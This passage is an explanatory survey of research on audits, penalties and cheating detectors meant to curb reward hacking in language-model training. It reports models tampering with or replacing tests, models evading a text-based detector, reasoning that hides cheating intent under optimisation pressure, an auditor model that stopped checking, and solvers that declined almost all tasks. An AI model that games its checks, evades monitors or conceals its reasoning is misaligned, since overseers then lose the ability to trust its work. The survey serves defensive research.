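Agarwal and colleagues also note that this equilibrium is not generally stable, so two models that learn gradually may never settle there. They propose adjusting both models' rewards during training to keep good answers common and audits rare.

### Committing to an audit rate

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that a larger penalty never hurts the principal, who sets the audit policy, and may help. This seems to contradict the inspection game. In their model, agents claim a payment that depends on private information, such as their savings. The principal announces an audit rate for each kind of claim before the agents decide what to report, and can't change the rates afterwards.

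If the penalty doubles, the principal can halve the audit rate without changing the expected penalty for lying. The agents then behave as before, and the principal pays for half as many audits.

In one example from Das and colleagues, two types of agent are equally common. An honest claim earns 1 for the low type and 2 for the high type. The penalty for a false high claim is 4, and each audit reduces the principal's payoff by 1. A low type gains 1 by lying, so it is indifferent when the principal audits 25% of high claims. Das and colleagues assume that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the principal, so the principal's payoff at that rate is 0.25. At any higher rate all agents tell the truth, and a rate just above 25% raises the payoff to almost 1.875. Doubling the penalty to 8 would lower the required rate to just over 12.5% and raise the payoff to almost 1.94. All agents are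 honest in both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from fewer audits.

The two results agree once the timing is clear. The figures below are for the inspection game with and without a commitment to audit slightly more often than the break-even rate.

| Deduction | Break-even audit rate | Violations if the auditor commits | Violations if the auditor can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 20% |
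| 30 | 3.3% | 0% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 20% |

In both cases, a larger deduction lowers the audit rate but doesn't change the violation rate. An auditor who has committed to auditing keeps checking even though every audit costs 2 and finds nothing. Without the commitment, the auditor would stop to save money, and an agent that expects this will violate the rule.

A larger deduction does reduce violations if the auditor has committed to an audit rate that was too low to deter them with the smaller deduction. In the first example, audits stayed at 5%, and raising the deduction from 10 to 30 made the agent comply.

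A training program makes this commitment if it audits a random 5% of outputs regardless of what it finds. Cutting the audit budget after a few clean weeks would break the commitment, as would training the auditor on how many violations it catches. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call the version with commitment leadership, because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy.

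A principal can also commit to an audit rate that varies. Das and colleagues let the principal announce a rule that raises or lowers the rate depending on the claims that come in. Under a mild condition on the penalties, such a rule does as well as a well-chosen fixed rate, but no better. Commitment requires the principal to follow the rule even when the audits stop finding anything.

The auditor also needs enough capacity to carry out its commitment. With 1,000 agents and the payments and penalties in the example, 250 audits or fewer can't rule out an outcome in which everyone makes the high claim. Each claim would then face at most a 25% chance of an audit, which is too low to make lying unprofitable.

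Flexibility can benefit an enforcer whose audits repair damage as well as deter it. In *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, Leshem and Tabbach study such an enforcer, who can either commit first and influence how many people violate the rule, or wait and match enforcement to the violations that occur.

### Larger penalties or more audits?

The proof by Das and colleagues, which assumes that only agents who lie are ever penalised, seems to favour rare audits with enormous penalties. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, whose lender also commits to its audit rates, allow for false accusations and recommend something different.

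Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and faking an application costs 0.2, for applicants who have no honest way to qualify. An applicant who fails an audit ends up 10 points worse off than one who is accepted, and an honest applicant is a fifth as likely to fail as a dishonest one. An audit rate of 8% is enough to stop the faking. Auditing more often than that only adds false accusations. Above 50%, honest applicants expect to lose more than acceptance is worth and stop applying. An agent in training would have the same incentive to stop working if audits wrongly penalised it often enough.

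Applicants respond only to the expected penalty, so an 8% audit rate with a loss of 10 deters them as much as a 16% rate with a loss of 5. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that ignores the harm to falsely accused applicants will choose the largest penalty allowed and the fewest audits. If the firm counts that harm, and the harm grows faster than the penalty, a moderate penalty with more audits is better. In the case they solve in full, where the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the best penalty doesn't depend on how much applicants gain by faking, so if that gain doubles, the firm should double the audit rate and keep the penalty the same.

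The best policy may also leave some violations undeterred. Some applicants lose less than others when an audit catches them, and deterring those who lose least may not be worth the effort. Continued gaming therefore does not prove that an audit policy has failed. The same applies to a single agent whose opportunities vary. If the expected deduction for a violation is 1.5 points, the agent will still commit any violation that gains it 2 points, and the designer has to decide whether those violations are worth preventing.

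Rare audits have another drawback for an agent that learns by trial and error, because it learns of the deduction only by incurring it. At an audit rate of 5%, an agent that violates a rule 20 times has a 36% chance of never losing a point, which leaves it with no experience of violations being penalized. At a rate of 50%, that chance is about one in a million. This may be why *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that frequent mild audits worked better in training than rare severe ones with the same expected deduction.

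## What have audits done when built into training?

In 2026, several research groups built audits into the training of language models, using similar set-ups. The model answers many prompts, and an easy-to-compute proxy reward scores every answer. The proxy may be a short test for code, or a reward model, a network trained to predict which answer people would prefer. An audit then checks a sample of the answers, and the training program lowers any undeserved reward.

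Nobody tells the model about the audits, so it can't weigh the odds of being caught as Becker's offender does. The deduction affects the model only through updates to its weights, so the result depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates.

### Scoring answers against each other

Most of these studies use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $K$ answers, typically 8 or 16. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage, which measures how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

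$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Some versions don't divide by $\sigma$. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

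An audit that merely takes back an undeserved reward can therefore have no effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, give the example of 16 answers to a programming problem, where a program earns 3.5 for passing a weak test and 0.5 for failing it. Four programs cheat the test and twelve fail it honestly. Without the division by $\sigma$, the advantages are:

| Audit | Reward for cheating | Advantage of cheating | Advantage of honest failure |
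|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Deducts 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deducts 6 | −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

With no audit, training pushes the model towards cheating. A deduction of 3 treats the cheating programs as failures, which stops the push but doesn't reverse it. This is the break-even point of the deterrence condition. A deduction of 6 pushes the model away from cheating as strongly as the weak test pushed it towards cheating.

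One correct program in the group would change the middle row, because it would raise the average reward above what the cheating programs receive. The smaller deduction therefore has the least effect on the hardest problems, where every honest attempt fails.

### Small frequent deductions or large rare ones

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested whether frequent audits or large deductions work better. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered general requests, and a reward model of the same size scored its answers. The gold score, which is the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models, served as a proxy for true quality.

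Without audits, 41% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in the gold score. The proxy favoured confident details whether or not they were true. After training, the model invented details when answering 97% of the test questions about things that don't exist, such as made-up laws, up from 83%.

An audit replaced the proxy score $z_p$ with the gold score $z_g$, and also deducted points if the proxy score was too generous. The reward for an audited answer was

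$$R = z_g - F\,\max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

where $F$ sets the size of the deduction and $\tau$ is a tolerance, which spared 90% of answers from before this training. The study kept the audit probability times $F$ at 1 and trained three models at each setting. Two other language models then compared the final answers with answers from before training.

| Audit probability | $F$ | Win rate over the starting model | Proxy gain without a matching gold gain |
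|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |

Across the three audited settings, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the rise came between audit probabilities of 2% and 5%. Raising the probability from 5% to 20% quadrupled the number of audits but added only half a percentage point, though three runs per setting are too few to tell exactly where the benefit levels off. Training on the gold score alone gave a win rate of 75.7%.

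Audits at 2% halved the unmatched gain, as audits at 5% did, but the judges hardly preferred the resulting answers to those of a model without audits (last column). Rare, large deductions discouraged overrated answers without making the answers much better.

The finding that frequency matters seems to conflict with a lemma that Li and colleagues prove. If training doesn't divide by $\sigma$, the average update from a given batch of answers depends only on the audit probability multiplied by the change in reward. Deducting 6 points from half of the cheating answers, for example, gives the same average update as deducting 60 points from 5% of them, since both lower the average reward for cheating by 3.

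Without the division by $\sigma$, an advantage is a reward minus an average of rewards, so its expected value depends only on the expected rewards. The update is a sum of these advantages, each multiplied by a direction that the audits don't affect, so the expected update also depends only on the expected rewards. This proof also covers the method in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which didn't use GRPO but compared each answer with the average of the others and didn't divide by $\sigma$.

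Part of the explanation is that its settings weren't quite equal. An audit also swaps the proxy score for the gold score, so the expected change in reward, with $p$ as the audit probability, is

$$-\,p\,(z_p - z_g) \;-\; pF\,\max(0,\; z_p - z_g - \tau)$$

Suppose the proxy overrates an answer by 1 point and the tolerance is 0.5. With $pF$ fixed at 1, the deduction lowers the expected reward by 0.5 at every audit rate. The swap lowers it by another 0.02 at a 2% audit rate, for a total of 0.52, and by another 0.2 at a 20% rate, for a total of 0.70. More frequent audits therefore discourage the overrated answer more.

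The study checked this with audits at 5% that made the swap but deducted nothing. These raised the win rate from 66.6% to 68.0%, a third of the gain from audits with the deduction. The swap should matter more at 20%, but the study didn't run the check at that rate.

Noise is the other likely reason. The lemma describes an average, but each update uses a limited sample. At a 2% audit rate, 85% of groups of eight answers contain no audit, and an audit that finds a violation deducts a very large amount. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 at the 2% rate, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits, so a few answers dominated each update. Training software also tends to rescale and clip large updates, so one big correction changes the weights less than many small ones would.

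Li and colleagues found direct evidence that the noise from partial audits does harm. In a task called Countdown-Code, a model with 3 billion parameters combines given numbers to reach a target and writes a test for its own solution. It can cheat by changing the target. They compared a full audit with a method that audits 28% of groups on average and enlarges the corrections to keep the average update the same. Both methods reduced cheating to about 2% or less, but the success rate on new problems was roughly 8 to 12 percentage points lower for models with partial audits.

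The lemma and the experiment are compatible. Settings with the same expected deduction can have the same average update but still train differently, because rarer audits make each update noisier.

The division by $\sigma$ in standard GRPO further limits the effect of large deductions. A huge deduction widens the spread of rewards, which increases $\sigma$, so in a group of $K$ answers the advantage of a caught answer can't fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, or about −2.5 when $K = 8$. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a group contains four cheating answers and four honest failures. An audit catches one cheating answer and sets its reward to −5.94, which gives it an advantage of −2.42. The three uncaught cheating answers still have the highest advantage in the group, +0.59, compared with +0.17 for the honest failures.

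### Which answers to audit

Which answers are audited can matter even more than how many. An uncaught cheating answer gains most when few others in its group pass the weak test. With the division by $\sigma$, its advantage in a group of 16 is 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, 1.68 if four pass, and 0.56 if twelve pass. Li and colleagues therefore audit the groups with the fewest passes first, checking every passing answer in each group until the budget runs out.

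The experiment used LeetCode programming problems and a model with 4 billion parameters. A program could cheat by supplying its own version of the function that tests it. A quarter of the answers cheated at the start of training, which lasted 40 steps. The audit budget covered a third of the passing answers, and an answer caught cheating received −2.5. The table gives the cheating rate over the last ten steps. Each row covers three runs, except the row without audits.

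| Audits | Reward if caught | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third of passing answers, at random | −2.5 | 46% to 56% |
| A third, in random whole groups | −2.5 | 36% to 52% |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0% to 0.2% |
| All passing answers | −2.5 | 0% |
| All passing answers | 0.5 | 1% to 21% |

The last two rows confirm the point about the size of the deduction. When a caught program received the same reward as an honest failure, some cheating continued even though the audits caught every case.

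Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many audits as choosing groups at random. The audit budget was a share of the passing answers, and fewer answers passed once the cheating stopped.

The table counts only programs that failed the real tests. Some programs replaced the test function but were also correct, so they passed the audits and training reinforced the replacement. By the end of training, 84% to 95% of all programs replaced the test function under random group audits, compared with at most 0.4% when audits started with the groups that had the fewest passes. The share of correct programs was about the same under both, so on LeetCode the better audits removed the cheating without noticeably improving the model's programming.

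In Countdown-Code, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first used 28% as many audits as a full audit and came within about 2 percentage points of its result on new problems. Giving those groups a higher chance of an audit also recovered most of the accuracy lost to the noisy partial audits, though Li and colleagues tried this only once.

However, audits can fail when they cover too few answers. In LeetCode, auditing 20% of passing answers stopped the cheating, while auditing 10% left it at 40% to 45%. At the 10% rate, lowering the reward for a caught answer to −11.5 helped only briefly. Cheating fell to 2% about halfway through the run, rose to 10% by the end, and reached 45% soon after training resumed. Multiplying the audited groups' change in advantage by 3.1, after the division by $\sigma$, cut cheating to 0.04%. Each result comes from a single run, but both fit the explanation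 that the division had cancelled most of the larger deduction.

The method also depends on a good share of the cheating being in groups with few passes. As cheating spreads, more groups fill up with passing answers, and these groups are audited last. In runs where a caught answer received 0.5, the share of cheating answers in groups with at least twelve passes grew from about half to over 80%. Auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes then worked no better than auditing eight random ones.

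*Rent-Seeking Language Models* found much less benefit from targeting. Its targeted audits checked an answer whenever one reward model scored it far higher than another did. The win rate reached 73.1%, higher than with random audits, but the share of answers audited rose from 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. Targeting added 0.26 percentage points to the win rate per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for randomly auditing 5% of answers. Disagreement between two reward models may identify suspicious answers, but it doesn't identify those where a correction would change the update most.

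A model can also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. In the targeted runs, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just under the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero, so this is only weak evidence of evasion.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), Moya, Thornley and Lin instead leave the proxy reward alone and use audits to estimate a separate correction against cheating. They remove the part of this correction that would directly change the proxy reward. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace a row of digits, with a proxy that checked only the last two. Ordinary GRPO raised the proxy reward but lowered accuracy. With the correction, accuracy rose and cheating fell at all three audit rates they tried, including 25%.

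Li and colleagues had less success with the idea in Countdown-Code. The original version ruined the model within one step, and in a single run of an adapted version, cheating rose to 65%. They note that the proxy still rewards cheating at every step. It isn't clear how much their changes contributed to the failure.

### Training the auditor as well

In all these experiments, a fixed rule decided which answers to audit. Agarwal and colleagues trained the auditor too, which tests the inspection game's prediction that an auditor may stop checking. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model with 7 billion parameters, as the solver and the auditor. The solver could write a program or decline the task, and the auditor could let the program pass or write a test meant to expose a bug.

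By default, the solver earned 1 for a correct program and lost 1 for a wrong one that the auditor caught. It earned 0.1 for declining or for a wrong program that the auditor missed. The auditor earned 1 for catching a wrong program but lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test.

Under these fixed rewards, the auditor almost stopped auditing. When checked just past the middle of training, it let programs pass 99.7% of the time. The solver then had no incentive to decline a task, because a wrong program earned the same reward as declining and a correct one earned ten times as much.

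Agarwal and colleagues attribute the auditor's collapse to the growing number of correct programs, which left it fewer errors to catch. But the solver still submitted wrong programs for about 60% of held-out samples at the end, so a competent auditor would have had plenty to catch. The 2-point deduction for invalid tests may have discouraged an auditor that wasn't yet good at writing valid ones.

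Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training with a controller that picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models with it for a while and scores the results on held-out tasks. The score reflects the designer's priorities, with 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for a declined task and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor misses. The controller is more likely to pick a set again if it led to higher scores.

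After 80 rounds, the solver submitted wrong programs for 28.6% of held-out samples. Under the default rewards, which were the best of the alternatives, the figure was 59.8%. The paper reports this difference as a 52% reduction in coding hallucinations.

Most of the reduction came from declining tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues prevented the trained solver from declining, 58% of its programs failed, slightly below the 62% of samples that had wrong programs before training. But the solver had learned which tasks to avoid, since 86% of its programs failed on tasks it would otherwise have declined. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, it submitted wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% for a solver trained with fixed rewards of 0 and 1, but it also solved fewer problems.

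In a side experiment, a solver trained without an auditor declined far more often. It earned 1 for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for declining. After training, it declined 97.5% of held-out tasks and solved 1.5%. In the main comparison, the solver trained alone earned nothing for declining. It kept answering, and submitted wrong programs for 62% of samples.

Declining everything earns 0.1 per task, while answering everything and getting 30% right would earn 0.3, so the collapse is probably a local optimum. If the experiment divided advantages by $\sigma$, as standard GRPO does, that may have led the solver there. When seven of eight answers fail and the eighth declines, declining has an advantage of about 2.5. A correct program among seven failures would have the same advantage, even though its reward is ten times as large. The solver would then quickly learn to decline hard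 tasks, and could start declining easier ones too. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

It is also unclear why the changing rewards worked. By the end, the controller's estimates for the eight sets were nearly equal, between 0.26 and 0.28, so no single set stands out as the cause. Switching between them may have kept the auditor active, but each method had only one training run, so chance could explain part of the difference.

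Agarwal and colleagues also suggest a safeguard against an idle auditor, though they haven't yet tested it in training. A stronger judge would review every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the judge found a mistake that the auditor had let through, both models would lose reward.

### If the expensive check is wrong

The LeetCode and Countdown-Code experiments treat the expensive check as reliable. Li and colleagues warn that a check with blind spots would push the model towards exploiting them, much as a loan applicant may fake an income figure if the lender mainly audits assets.

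False alarms could be just as harmful. Suppose the only correct program in a group of 16 fails a faulty audit and receives −2.5. After division by $\sigma$, its advantage is −3.75 instead of +3.75, so the model learns to avoid a correct solution. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first would concentrate these mistakes on hard problems, where correct solutions are rarest.

The gold score in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* also comes from reward models, which a policy can learn to exploit. The study therefore used separate judges for its main result. In a preliminary test, these judges agreed with the gold score on about 86% of answer pairs.

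All of these studies are preprints on small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters), and most comparisons use one to three training runs. Li and colleagues' main runs lasted only 40 steps, so cheating might return with longer training. They could also run their full checks on every answer, so it is unclear how well the method would work when audits are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong.

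## Do penalties for detected cheating remove the cheating?

Audits cover only a sample of answers because each check is expensive. If a cheaper detector can score every answer, the designer can subtract its score from the reward throughout training:

$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda\,\psi$$

Here $R$ is the task reward and $\psi$ is the detector's score, from 0 for an answer that looks honest to 1 for one that looks like cheating. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the detector penalty.

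The penalty depends on what the detector registers, which may differ from what the model did. If a deduction is based on a log entry, for example, a clean log earns more reward whether or not the model behaved well.

Suppose a model earns 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 otherwise. A cheating detector gives a score of 0.9 to cheating it recognises, 0.2 to all other code and 0 to an empty answer.

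| Answer | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Cheating that the detector recognises | 0.1 | −0.8 | −8 |
| Cheating that the detector misses | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Honest failure | −0.2 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a penalty weight of 1, detected cheating still gets a higher reward than an honest failure, so a model that can't solve a problem does better to cheat. A weight of 2 reverses that. At a weight of 10, the detector's low suspicion scores for ordinary code lead to penalties larger than the reward for passing, so the model does best to submit nothing. At every weight, undetected cheating gets the same reward as an honest solution, and it is often easier to produce. Training can therefore make undetected cheating more common, so a detector that was accurate before training may become much less accurate.

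A human judge can have the same blind spots. In a robotics experiment from 2017, people watched video clips of a simulated hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, without changing the size of the reward.

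### A detector that misses nothing

The most favourable evidence comes from an arithmetic task in which cheating is unusually easy to detect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the task, and Li and colleagues used it in their audit experiments. The model returns a solution file and a test file, so it can write an expression that reaches the target number or edit the files so that a wrong expression passes.

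Six of eight open models never learned to cheat when rewarded for passing the test. Some of the six did learn to cheat after Khalifa and colleagues first trained them on 15,599 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems.

Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning with a flat penalty $p$ for cheating. A correct solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a solution that passed by cheating earned $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Cheating fell below 20% with all three penalties, and larger penalties worked better. The share of problems the model really solved recovered and kept rising.

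This happened even though cheating still earned at least 0.25, more than an honest failure, because the training method, GRPO, compares answers to the same problem with each other. Suppose $p$ is 0.5, and four of eight answers are correct while the other four are cheats. The average reward is 0.75, so cheating is 0.25 below average and training discourages it. If one answer is a cheat and the other seven are honest failures, cheating is 0.44 above average and training encourages it. A penalty below 1 therefore steers the model towards honest solutions on problems it can sometimes solve, but not on those it can't. That may be why some cheating remained.

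The penalty also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training. Khalifa and colleagues tested the models on two sets of ordinary programming problems and measured how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests involved cheating. As the training penalty increased, that share fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the harder LeetCodeDataset. On these problems, the models mostly cheated by copying expected answers from the visible tests, a practice the penalty for tampering had never covered. Even at 15%, the HumanEval share remained above the original model's 3%. Another language model judged which solutions involved cheating, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

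Other remedies had mixed results in Countdown-Code. Telling the model not to tamper with the test reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, but the stricter of two such prompts also reduced correct solutions to zero. Removing the cheating examples before the first stage of training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

Tampering is easy to detect here because the original test passes only for a correct expression. Every undeserved pass must therefore involve a forbidden edit, which a program can find by comparing the files before and after. The experiment used the true answer to identify cheating for the penalty, which catches the same cases, so the result shows what a penalty can do when detection is perfect.

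Most cheating doesn't leave such a clear trace. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a simple check for edited tests separates cheating from honest attempts at the same problem. It used the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a cheating attempt higher than an honest one, so guessing gets 0.5. The check's AUC was 0.92 when the model could edit the tests, but fell to 0.5 when the tests were read-only and the model cheated in its own program instead.

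### Detectors that make mistakes

Jiang and colleagues then used imperfect detectors as penalties. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on programming problems with read-only tests. The model's reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the penalty $\lambda\psi$. They prompted it to pass by any means necessary and told it that printing the expected outputs would count as success. With a neutral prompt, the model cheated in only about 1% of attempts, so the experiment shows how well a penalty counteracts explicit encouragement to cheat.

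The main comparison was between two detectors, both small classifiers that read the model's internal states. HackTrace uses the states the model already computes while writing code. The self-report detector feeds the finished files back into the model, adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully, supplies the answer "Yes", and reads the internal state at that point.

The table gives results on new problems over the first 120 training steps. Cheating is measured as a share of the programs that passed the visible tests, and honest passes as a share of all attempts. The mixed set adds problems whose visible tests contain a wrong answer, so no honest solution can pass those tests.

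| Training problems | $\lambda$ | Cheating, HackTrace | Cheating, self-report | Honest passes, HackTrace | Honest passes, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 0 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Correct tests | 2 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 28.7% | 29.2% |
| Correct tests | 10 | 4.7% | 3.8% | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| Mixed | 0 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
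| Mixed | 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| Mixed | 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

The 15.5% is an uncertain figure. It averages eight runs, and an appendix table with only four runs gives 2.8% for the same setting.

A program that passes without cheating can still be incorrect. Under the stronger HackTrace penalties, only 16% to 17% of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests. Without a penalty, 3% to 6% did, so the penalties improved real performance as well as reducing cheating.

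The weights that worked roughly match the calculated ones. At a weight of 1, HackTrace gave an average score of 0.89 to cheating passes and 0.05 to failures, so cheating earned 0.11 and failing earned −0.05. For cheating to earn less than failing, the weight would have to exceed 1/(0.89 − 0.05), or about 1.2. The self-report detector's scores were 0.67 and 0.13, so it would need a weight of about 1.9. A weight of 2 is enough for both detectors.

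The order of rewards doesn't explain everything. At a weight of 0.5, HackTrace gave cheating passes higher scores than the self-report detector did, yet models trained with it cheated more. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this. At a weight of 1, results under the two detectors diverged with further training. Over steps 260 to 360, cheating had fallen to 0% under HackTrace but was at 50.9% under the self-report detector. Honest passes were at 21.3% and 12.5%, respectively.

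Comparing rewards within one group of answers suggests a reason for that second result. Suppose two of eight answers pass honestly, one cheats and five fail. At each detector's average scores, the cheating answer's reward is 0.12 below the group average under HackTrace and 0.14 above it under the self-report detector. So on problems with honest solutions, the HackTrace penalty discourages cheating, while the self-report penalty still leaves it encouraged. Only six runs per detector went this far, so chance may also have contributed.

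### What the labels leave out

The way training examples are labelled can give a cheating detector blind spots. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained to count an attempt as cheating only if it fooled the tests were poor at recognising failed attempts. Where the model could edit the tests, these detectors' AUC for all cheating attempts ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, and most did worse than guessing. The same kinds of detector scored 0.95 to 0.998 after training on every attempt, successful or not.

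The detectors in the table had learned from labels that missed many failed attempts. With more complete labels and a different way of combining the internal states, HackTrace reduced cheating to 1.5% at a weight of 10, with 30.8% honest passes. The self-report detector, with the same labels, reduced cheating to 3.9%, with 32.8% honest passes.

The incomplete labels did more harm in longer training. Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of runs to step 360 at a weight of 10. Under the original self-report detector, the share of empty answers rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at the end, and honest passes fell from 18.5% to 2.2%. The cheating rate was 0%, so a designer who tracked only that number would have thought the penalty had worked. Under HackTrace, honest passes were still at 21.8%.

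Between steps 61 and 120, the self-report penalty on honest passes had averaged 1.99 points, nearly twice the reward for a pass. The detector rated few of these programs as suspicious. Their average score was about 0.2, but the weight of 10 made the penalty large, as in the last column of the first table.

Better labels mostly solved the problem. The self-report detector trained on them kept honest passes at 26.2% over the last hundred steps, with 0.5% cheating. Jiang and colleagues also tried ignoring scores below 0.5, which spares most honest code. With the original labels, this kept honest passes at 17.1%, but 5.2% of passes involved cheating.

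### When the model changes

A third kind of detector looked only at the words in the finished files. Before it became part of the reward, it had an AUC of 0.95. During the first 120 steps it worked about as well as the others, with 4.7% cheating on new problems. But over the next 120 steps, cheating rose again, to 46% of the passing answers in training. The detector's AUC on those answers fell to 0.14, so it usually rated cheating as more honest than honest work. It gave 339 of 344 cheating programs a score below 0.5. Most of these programs came from a few runs, so the detector doesn't fail this way every time.

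The HackTrace detector, which was not used in that training, flagged 96% of the same programs. A designer can therefore keep a second detector out of the reward and use it to check whether the first still works.

Text-based detection sometimes worked. A detector based on 22 simple measurements of the code and tests held the cheating rate to 1.2% over steps 140 to 240, with 33.3% honest passes. Over the same steps, the improved HackTrace detector had less cheating (0.5%) but also fewer honest passes (24.5%). So in this task, a designer could do well without reading internal states.

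Monitoring a model's internal states doesn't rule out evasion either. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning gave models an incentive to evade detectors of this kind. Their own runs lasted at most 360 steps, and they didn't test a model that was trying to avoid detection.

### Adding penalties during training

In the coding studies, researchers could define cheating in advance. That is harder when the reward comes from a reward model, because nobody knows which habits it will score too highly. Fixed penalties for length or format cover only the habits the designer thought of. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead let a second language model add penalties during training.

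Every five steps, this model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for habits that the reward model seems to score highly. It can then propose one new penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list of penalties, and the answer loses 0.5 points for each one that applies. A penalty stays on the list until no sampled answer triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters to write counselling replies and, separately, short stories. They measured quality with outside benchmarks.

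| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Stories | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The reward model gave its highest scores to the policies trained without penalties, although their quality was falling. For counselling, the same language model proposed the penalties and judged the benchmark, which could have biased the comparison, but two other judges also preferred the policy trained with penalties.

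The penalties reduced the unwanted habits without eliminating them. In counselling, the second model found 20 habits during training. The rarer ones disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones continued at low rates to the end. After training on the reward model alone, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With penalties, the average was still between zero and two. The average without penalties had almost tripled during training, so it must have started at around one and a half. The penalties therefore seem to have mostly kept the habits from spreading, rather than removing them.

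Under this formula, we would expect some habits to persist, because a habit that adds more than 0.5 to the reward model's score still raises the total reward. The deduction also fits the problem only roughly, because the designer wants variety across many replies, while the penalty applies to each reply separately. A single reply that begins with "Okay" does no harm, but without penalties about 60% of counselling replies came to begin that way.

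The method also always adds a penalty after the behavior it targets has appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread as fast as before until the list included a penalty for them.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model itself. They collected about 15,000 pairs of answers, each with a good answer that triggered no penalty and another answer that triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original examples and retrained the reward model. When they trained a new policy on it, benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Most of the habits the policy developed this time were new.

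The usual test of a reward model did not reveal either failure. The old model matched human preferences on 78.5% of test pairs, and the new model on 78.6%. The test uses a fixed set of answers, but a policy keeps producing different ones during training.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought can reveal cheating that the answer conceals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that reasoning without direct supervision may still show an intention to misbehave, even when training rewards the model for keeping that intention out of its answers. A designer could also give this reasoning to the detector, but penalising reasoning that reveals cheating could remove the evidence while the cheating continues. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model under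 stronger optimisation pressure hid its intent and kept cheating at a high rate.

OpenAI tries to keep chains of thought away from the automated graders that help set rewards, but according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, it accidentally graded them in some of the training of its recent models. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the accident didn't make the models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also reports that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't seem to reduce monitorability much, where monitorability is how well a monitor can predict behaviour such as deception.

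Grading only the answer can still change the reasoning, because the same model writes both. Baldo and colleagues' reward model scored only the finished stories, but without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum behind the writing prompts still rose from 1% to 59%.

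## Does adding terms or changing weights close the loopholes?

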